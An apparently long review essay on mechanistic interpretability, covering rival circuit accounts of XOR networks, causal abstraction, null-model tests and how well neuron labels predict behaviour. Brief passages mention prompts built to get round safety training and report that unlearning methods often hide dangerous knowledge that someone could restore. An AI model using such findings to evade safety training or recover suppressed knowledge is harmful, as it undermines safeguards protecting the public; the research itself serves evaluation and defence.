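
One neuron can have several readings. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on, and 2 when both are on. The neuron detects that at least one input is on if we count any activity above 0.5 as a signal, and that both are on if we count only activity above 1.5. Each choice limits how we can read later neurons, but more than one combination of readings may still produce XOR.

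For the algorithm-first route, the researchers tested two procedures. The not-both procedure checks whether at least one input is on and whether the two are not both on. The one-alone procedure checks whether only the first input is on and whether only the second is on.

| Input A | Input B | Not-both: at least one on? | Not-both: not both on? | One-alone: only A on? | One-alone: only B on? | Output of either procedure |
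|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They looked for neurons that matched a procedure's steps, and tested each match with activation patching. A match was perfect if the output always changed as the procedure predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure. More than one procedure therefore matched the network, and a procedure could match it in more than one place. Several circuits also reproduced the behaviour, and each circuit could be interpreted in several ways.

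The conflict is probably smaller than the counts suggest, because a circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection are counted as two circuits. The activity of the neuron that takes values 0, 1 or 2 gives the number of inputs that are on, and both readings describe part of that. Unless the network carries out both procedures side by side, they are harder to reconcile, because only one of them ever distinguishes A alone from B alone.

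The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 by the circuit-first route and from 8 to 3,700 by the algorithm-first route. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit reading. In a somewhat larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer accounts, at least up to four gates, probably because they had less spare capacity. It is hard to say what these two effects imply for language models, which are far larger but also perform far more tasks.

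### Matching an algorithm to a network

This use of activation patching comes from the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can translate the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables in a way that preserves the effects of interventions. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change to the algorithm.

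Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a task in which a network sees two pairs of shapes and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Suppose the network sees two circles, then a star and a moon, and answers "no". We replace the activity that supposedly stores the result for the star and moon with activity from a run in which that pair was two stars. If the network uses this algorithm, it should now answer "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

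In a network trained on this task, researchers could not find separate groups of neurons for the two verdicts. They found the verdicts only when they rotated the space of activity and looked at directions in it instead of single neurons. A rotation is a simple way to map the network's activity onto the verdicts, but the definition of causal abstraction allows much more complicated mappings.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. Their proof assumes that:

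- the possible inputs form a list, even if the list is infinite, as they do for text;
- every layer keeps all the information about the input;
- every layer could lead to any of the possible outputs, given suitable activity;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

These assumptions suggest that the translation can identify the input from a layer's activity, run the algorithm itself, and supply whatever activity makes the later layers give the algorithm's answer. If so, the algorithm is in the translation rather than in the network.

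Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations on Pythia language models, using the task of completing a sentence with "Mary". Their algorithm checks whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, and gives the name that should come next. With a flexible enough translation, it matched models with random weights 100% of the time, although these models can't do the task at all. A perfect match with such a translation therefore can't show that a trained model uses the algorithm.

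Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem earlier, arguing that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, claims that a system implements a computation become trivial. Some philosophers replied that the mapping must also preserve cause and effect. Sutter's result is stronger because its mappings do preserve the effects of interventions.

### What makes a match informative

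One remedy is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance during training and came close to perfect only at the end. This result looks much more sensible, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear translations. Linear translations also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

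Someone who allowed only linear translations would miss some of the ways networks can store information. For example, researchers have found small recurrent networks that remember a sequence of symbols by using a vector's direction to encode each symbol and its magnitude to encode the symbol's position.

Another remedy is to test the translation on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the translation on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. This suggests that the translation had learned facts about particular names instead of finding where the model represents their order.

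Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some translation exists, but they deny that this always explains much. We usually want an explanation to cover cases we haven't observed. If a child uses the algorithm above to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows, provided they can tell up from down. A translation that we have to rebuild for every new kind of input doesn't give us reason to expect this.

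This seems the right response, though it gives up the hope that interventions alone could distinguish an explanation from a good fit.

### Labels that also fit untrained networks

Untrained networks also pose a problem for labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They had a language model label a sample of features from each, then scored the labels by how well they predicted where the features were active.

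In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained models, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred.

This is probably because random weights scramble the input consistently, so each word still produces its own pattern of activity. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "because", and the label "active on the word 'because'" is correct. But the label describes the input text rather than anything the network has learned to do.

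Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models that the average scores had hidden. Features in later layers of trained models were active on a wider variety of words, while features in random models mostly remained tied to one word or a few. The labels therefore had some value, but a high average score was poor evidence that they described learned computation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes checking for this routinely. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of places they tested.

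The proposal is to apply the same method to the trained network and to several null models, which are networks that lack the mechanism in question, such as copies with random weights. If B is the number of null models, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 null models does as well as the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Researchers often need to train only the probe, so the test takes fairly little compute.

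The paper tries this on probes that predict whether a film review is positive from the activity of BERT. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did reliably better than probes on random copies of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. Much of the information about parts of speech is already present in the word vectors and remains after a pass through random layers, so the other layers can contain it even though their probes didn't beat those on the random copies.

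The null model therefore has to suit the claim. In a test of whether Pythia-160M stores the locations of places, the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the later layers. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, which supports the claim that the trained layers do something with location. A comparison with guessing could not have shown this.

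Beating random networks is still a low standard, as the paper says. Rival accounts of the same network can all meet it.

### Two paths to the same answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of how this can happen. A network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either is 1. Researchers want to know which circuit produces the output.

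If they ablate only A or only B by setting it to 0, the output is still correct, so either part alone looks like the circuit. The table compares the network with three accounts of it. In each account, parts outside the circuit have no effect.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, with A set to 1 | X = 0, with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction if the circuit is A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
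| Prediction if the circuit is B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction if the circuit is A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All of these accounts fit the normal outputs, but only one also fits the results of two extra interventions. Adding interventions can only reduce the number of accounts that fit perfectly, so this is a general way to narrow them down. In a large model, though, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the competing accounts. For example, GPT-2 small's backup name movers do little until someone ablates the name movers.

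Interventions also may not rule out all rivals. The 159 perfect matches in the XOR network had already passed every swap of the kind that separates A from B here.

### Whether we need a single account

Perhaps we shouldn't expect a single correct account of a network. Physicists can describe a pendulum with Lagrange's equations or with Hamilton's, which take different quantities as basic but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention these two theories and suggest that several accounts of a network may be acceptable if each supports prediction and control.

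This reply is convincing when the accounts agree about every possible intervention, but the rival accounts of XOR disagree about some. Suppose someone wants the network to stop responding to B alone while still responding to A alone. If the one-alone procedure is correct, they can switch off the part that detects "only B". The not-both procedure has no step that separates these cases, so if it is correct, there is no such part to switch off.

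In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a related objection to judging accounts only by their usefulness. They argue that an account's success on one task is evidence about other tasks only if it rules out accounts that would succeed on the first and fail on the others. They cite edits to a model's stored facts that stop working when someone paraphrases the question. An engineer could be satisfied with such an edit for a while, but would want to know why it worked before relying on it.

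### Choosing the shorter account

When several accounts fit, scientists often prefer the simplest. One way to make this more exact is to choose the account with the shortest full description, counting the algorithm, the translation that connects it to the network, and a list of any cases the account gets wrong. This would count heavily against the match between the name algorithm and an untrained model, because the algorithm takes one line to write down but the translation is itself a neural network, which takes much longer to describe.

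Short descriptions may have an advantage beyond convenience. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that people and neural networks both tend to learn in ways that compress what they have seen. If so, a short description is more likely to resemble what the network learned and to remain correct on new inputs.

Simplicity also affects whether we can say that a neuron has failed at its function. "Detects dates" fits the date neuron well but not perfectly, because the neuron is active on "3/4 cup of flour". We could instead say that it detects dates and also fractions in recipes. This longer account fits perfectly, but it makes the mistake part of the neuron's function. Geiger and colleagues point out that an internal state can misrepresent something only if we are willing to prefer an account that fits slightly less well. Simplicity is one reason to prefer it, and another is that the rest of the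 system treats the odd response as an error to correct.

We can't always choose between explanations by picking the simplest, though. In the network with two paths, the account that mentions only A is as simple as the one that mentions only B, and because A and B are interchangeable, no fair measure could rank one account above the other. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that we should reject a completely different explanation just because it needs one more neuron.

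The length of an account also depends on the language used to state it. With AND, OR and "not both" as building blocks, the not-both procedure takes three steps and the one-alone procedure takes at least four. With OR and "this but not that", the one-alone procedure takes three and the not-both procedure takes four, even if we let it check for "both" instead of "not both". To choose between the procedures by length, we would need an independent reason to think that one set of building blocks is closer to what the network does.

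### Comparing networks

Researchers can also ask whether two networks work the same way without first deciding how either one works. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

To test this, they make variants of a model by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't change how it does the task. They then measure how well a linear function can convert one model's activity into another's. If two models work alike, a variant of one should, on average, be no closer to its original than to the other model. The score, called congruity, is 1 when the comparison can't distinguish the models and 0 when it always can.

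They tried this on models that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the numbers and two that count them, and made 100 models for each. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between models that sorted in different ways, and averaged 0.01 between a model that sorted and one that counted. All the models gave nearly the same answers, so the test detected differences that their behaviour would not have revealed.

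On the task with "Mary" and "John", congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies of the circuits, which found that each family does the task in its own way. A few pairs of models from different families were more alike than expected, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

A result like this helps to exclude some explanations. If an explanation fits Pythia-160M but not Pythia-2.8B, which seems to work in the same way, it probably describes a detail of one model rather than the mechanism. But researchers can't use congruity to choose between two explanations that fit both models equally well. They also need a circuit before they can run the test, because they have to know which components they can safely alter. If several circuits fit, the result could depend on which one they choose.

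### Claiming no more than the tests support

Joshi and colleagues recommend matching claims to the evidence. They apply Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which separates three kinds of question, to a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A layer's activity predicts whether the model will refuse | Whether the layer helps to produce refusals |
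| Intervention | Changing that activity makes refusals more common on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on other prompts |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt that the model answered, the change would have produced a refusal | Whether the same is true of other prompts |

Activation patching is an intervention that can show that changing a component is enough to alter the output on average, but not that the component is necessary or that no other component would have the same effect. A patching experiment therefore does not by itself support the claim "this is the mechanism".

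Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They judged a claim's strength largely by its verb, so someone who writes "encodes" out of habit may count as overclaiming. The result is therefore better evidence of how researchers word their claims than of what they believe.

When several accounts survive, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. Such a report resembles Hempel's weaker conclusion, that some member of a class must be present, but it can be much more informative because researchers can state exactly what the surviving accounts imply. In the network with two paths, "either A or B is enough" correctly predicts that cutting one path changes nothing and that cutting both keeps the output at 0. "A is the mechanism" wrongly predicts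 that cutting A alone would keep the output at 0, even though it sounds more like an explanation.

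## Do assigned functions predict what a model will do on new inputs?

New text may distinguish between accounts that fit everything researchers have measured. For example, the label "detects dates" implies that a neuron will be active on dates the labeller hadn't considered, which researchers can test. Using such a label to predict what the model will write is much harder.

### How a label gets a score

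*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) describes an automatic test of whether a neuron's label predicts its activity on new text. GPT-4 was given passages with the neuron's activity marked on each token and wrote a short label. Another model, called the simulator, then used only this label to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of other passages. The score is essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activity. It is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly, and about 0 if the predictions are useless.

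Suppose someone scores the label "detects dates" on the phrases "due on 4 May" and "add 3/4 cup flour", with these invented activities.

| | due | on | 4 | May | add | 3/4 | cup | flour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulator's guess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is about 0.77 over all eight tokens but 1 over the first four, so a researcher whose test passages included no recipes would think the label was perfect.

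Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI conceded that the vast majority scored poorly. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label based on how the neuron responded to them, but people still wrote better labels than GPT-4.

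Even a high score doesn't show what a neuron does, because the simulator predicts only when the neuron is active. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, and the same label would score equally well in both cases.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the neuron labels from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* more strictly, in two ways. The first test counted a label as right only if the neuron was active on every text that mentioned the concept it named and on no others. The second intervened on the neuron to find out whether the model used it to handle that concept. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the causal effect that the labels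 implied.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the labels given to BERT's neurons change with the choice of texts. They collected the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. In text from the website Quora, the sentences were questions about what songs meant. On Wikipedia, they began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each collection alone would have suggested a confident label. Across four collections, the 25 neurons they examined averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

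Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and only 14% of the sets of random sentences. A clear pattern in the sentences that activate a neuron most is therefore weak evidence that the neuron has a specific function. But these "neurons" were single coordinates of BERT's final vector, not units inside an MLP. This may be one reason later studies of MLP neurons had better results.

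### Neurons with one main job

In most recent language models, a neuron's activity is the product of two numbers:

a = f(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g and u are lists of weights, and f acts as a gate by keeping the first number near zero unless g · x is large enough. When the gate is open, the activity can be positive or negative. The neuron adds a × v to the stream, so negative activity adds the opposite of v. One neuron can therefore do different jobs depending on the sign of its activity. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles.

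In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also started the 2023 OpenAI project that found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Models, tools and standards have all changed since then, so the difference between the two percentages doesn't measure how much cleaner the neurons themselves have become.

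Cammarata warns against relying on the exact number, because it depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one considers a single function. One neuron for the Titanic also seemed to have unrelated functions. In many of those cases, the next word was "boat", which the analysis missed because it covered only earlier text.

The idea of one job with offshoots can also be too loose to predict a neuron's activity. Another neuron at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata thinks that most apparently unrelated jobs grew in this way. That may be a good answer to the presence question, but nobody who knew only that the neuron detected "iy" would have predicted its activity on "do it yourself".

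### Sparsity, modes and descriptions

A more systematic study by Cammarata's colleagues, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small MLPs called experts. To test how much of the neurons' activity matters, the researchers first kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each token's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A label that covers only a neuron's strong activity can therefore cover most of what the neuron contributes.

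Next, they took the cases where each neuron was strongly active and traced which earlier neurons had activated it and which later neurons used its output. They grouped cases with similar connections into "modes". Passages on quite different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in both. A mode is close to Cummins's idea of a function because it depends on what the neuron contributes to the rest of the system. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One exception was a neuron for Colorado, which had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

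AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways.

| Test | What someone has to do with the description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% correct |
| Simulation | Predict the neuron's strong activity token by token | Restores 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron |
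| Input synthesis | Write text that activates the neuron | More activity than on any text in a 10-billion-token collection |

They also tested mode classification, the task of telling which of a neuron's modes a case belongs to. For the Colorado neuron, that would mean separating the mountains from the storms.

The detection result is less impressive than it looks, because random text is an easy comparison. "Historical writing" would be a poor label for the date neuron, but it would often be enough to tell passages full of dates from random ones. A harder test would use near misses, such as "4 men" and "3/4 cup". The judge would also raise many false alarms for neurons that are rarely active. If a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right about 95% of both active and inactive passages, then in 10,000 passages the judge would find 9 or 10 of the 10 real cases and wrongly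 report about 500 others.

Input synthesis tests a description on new inputs, because the text is newly written. It shows that some text fitting the description strongly activates the neuron, but it doesn't rule out that other text does too. An agent could write a page of dates that activates the date neuron more than any page on the internet, even if the neuron also responds to recipes.

Simulation is the most relevant of these tests to what the model does. Bills and colleagues simulated a neuron's activity from its description and compared the result with its real activity, whereas Tigges and colleagues put the simulated activity into the model and measured how well the model then predicted text. If ablating a neuron did 0.10 nats of restorable damage to those predictions, the simulated activity would repair 0.073 nats.

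### The neuron that adds "John"

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined the complaint that neurons mix unrelated concepts. They studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. To read a neuron's output, they used the J-lens, a technique from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that finds a vector for each word in the model's vocabulary. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

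One example is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This neuron adds "John" when a prompt calls for the name of the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and also when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. A list of activating passages would include computer security and the New Testament, which suggests a neuron with two unrelated jobs. The automatic label for what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John", although that is what these cases have in common.

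The neuron's gate opens only when its activity is negative, so the neuron adds the opposite of v. A researcher who only looked up which words v promotes would have concluded that the neuron promotes those words, when it suppresses them.

"Adds John" is a better label for predicting the effects of an intervention. It implies that ablating the neuron should make "John" less likely in both contexts, and that making its activity more strongly negative might produce a "John" where none belongs. But someone who knew only this label couldn't predict when the neuron will be active, including whether it also helps with John Lennon.

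The 1% figure is consistent with the older finding that neurons respond to many unrelated things. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, and that vector can represent one concept even if the neuron responds in many different contexts. Shone and Dunlap tested whether the concept depends on the layer by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that it stayed roughly the same across most layers.

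### From one neuron to the whole model

Predicting perfectly what the John neuron will do might not be enough to predict the model's answer. Suppose the neuron adds 0.5 to the score of "John" when the question is about the fourth Gospel, while other neurons together add 6. The model will probably answer "John" with or without it. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact.

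Goodfire's simulation test only partly closes this gap. It measures the model's predictions, but it replaces only one neuron's activity while the rest of the model runs normally. Researchers could test whether descriptions explain an answer by replacing the activity of hundreds of neurons at once with activity simulated from their descriptions. Scores for single neurons don't show whether the errors would largely cancel or add up until the model wrote nonsense.

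There may be a great many neurons to describe. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a small study posted on the forum LessWrong, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of ordinary models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

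The study also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% leaves out an expert that every token passes through. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. The study is a single post by a pseudonymous group and other researchers should repeat it, but the measurement is simple and the rise appears in every family of ordinary models tested. The study measured the neurons a model needs to predict text in general, and a single behaviour may need far fewer.

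Another objection is that a description may work on ordinary test passages but fail on gibberish, on prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, or on a pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the forum author testingthewaters raises this problem and points out that people want interpretability mainly for unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. Predicting that a model will answer "John" to "Who wrote the fourth Gospel?" would not meet this standard, because anyone who knows the answer can make the same prediction from the prompt.

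### Neurons that control an answer

Some experiments do connect labelled neurons with what a model says. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared pairs of openings such as "The parents", which should continue with "are", and "The parent", which should continue with "is". Each neuron received a score:

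score = (change in its activity between the openings) × (rise in the lead of "are" over "is" per unit of activity)

If a neuron's activity is 3 after "The parents" and 1 after "The parent", and each unit of activity raises the lead of "are" by 0.4, the neuron's score is (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.8. The researchers estimated the effect of each unit of activity with a simplified version of the calculation that held the nonlinear steps fixed. They then tested the highest-scoring neurons in the original model.

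One study chose neurons using 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 new pairs. The model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb when the researchers left about 200 neurons alone and replaced the activity of all the other MLP neurons with its average. When they replaced the activity of those 200 instead, the model lost nearly all of that preference. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features had to be about the same size. The new sentences followed the same templates as the old ones, so the result supports predictions about new nouns more than about new kinds of sentence.

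Arora and colleagues also asked the instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", a model can first work out that Dallas is in Texas. Their method found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful labels and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied the activity of one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state, as the label implied. Scaling the other groups also changed the answer as expected, except for "state", which left it the same. The researchers chose both the 23 neurons and the strength of each intervention, which made it easier to find effects that fitted the labels.

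A test on a single neuron is more convincing because it covered 50 such questions. The neuron's automatic label was the word "is" when referring to state capitals, and the researchers thought its job was to make the model name a capital. If so, a model without the neuron's normal contribution might stop a step early and name the state. By varying the neuron's activity from zero to twice its normal level, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in more than half of the questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron's assigned function predicted a particular wrong answer, though only under an intervention and for questions of one form.

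The six groups match those that Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found in a different model in 2025. They used attribution graphs, which show how features contributed to each other and to the answer on one prompt. Their features came from a trained substitute for the model's MLPs. They reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their published cases are the successes. That figure measures how often the researchers felt they had learned something, not how often their predictions were correct.

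Arora and colleagues point out that trained substitutes only approximate the model, which leaves error terms that nobody can interpret. Working with the model's own neurons avoids this. But both methods hold the attention patterns fixed, so neither explains why a head attended to "Dallas".

### AI agents as explainers

People need a long time to work out the functions in even one circuit. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested whether AI agents could do it. They used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs, so the function of each of the 163 components was known. One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", using one component to mark each "x" and another to work out the fraction.

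The agents were told which components belonged to the circuit but not what each one did. For each component, an agent observed its activity, proposed a function, and wrote code to test the proposal by intervening on the component. If the test failed, the agent could propose another function, up to three in all.

| Model running the agent | Right type of job | Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | Right account of the whole task | Code that ran without error |
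|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

There were only five types of job, and an agent that always chose the most common one would have been right 44% of the time. The three stronger models usually proposed functions that fitted their observations, but they went wrong more often when testing those proposals. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but nearly half of its code failed.

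A correct description of the task is also poor evidence that an agent has found out what the circuit's parts do, since the agent could work out the task from the examples of inputs and outputs it was given. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their procedure. It identified the task about 77% of the time, as often as their own agent did. But it intervened on the circuit in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and worked out the task from the examples without loading the model in the other 4.

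The researchers also tested a circuit of ten components that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model. Some of these components seemed to contain the answer but made little difference when altered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and two partly correctly, and GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had described the small circuits best, got seven wrong, often because it mistook activity that went along with the answer for activity that produced it.

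### Failures predicted in advance

Predicting a failure that nobody has seen yet would be especially useful. The clearest example is still Wang and colleagues' correct prediction that a second "Mary" would cause GPT-2 small to make mistakes, although someone could have guessed this without knowing the circuit.

Finding a planted problem is easier, and Shone and Dunlap's comparisons of fine-tuned models with the originals help with this. They also chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, and used them to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An assigned function can therefore help sort new text, although someone with enough labelled examples can usually do better without it.

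Shone and Dunlap's work on "unlearning" comes closer to providing a warning of failure. Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out a cyberattack, and then check that it does badly on questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and studying neurons helped show how. A low test score would then be falsely reassuring, because someone might find a way to restore the knowledge.

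Barez and colleagues think it is still unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough for the most serious failures that tests of behaviour miss. A direct experiment could give two teams of agents the same model's ordinary inputs and outputs, but give only one team descriptions of the model's neurons and circuits. Each team would list 50 new prompts on which it expected the model to fail, and predict the wrong answers, before anyone ran them. If the team with the descriptions predicted 20 failures correctly and the other team predicted 19, the descriptions would have added almost nothing.
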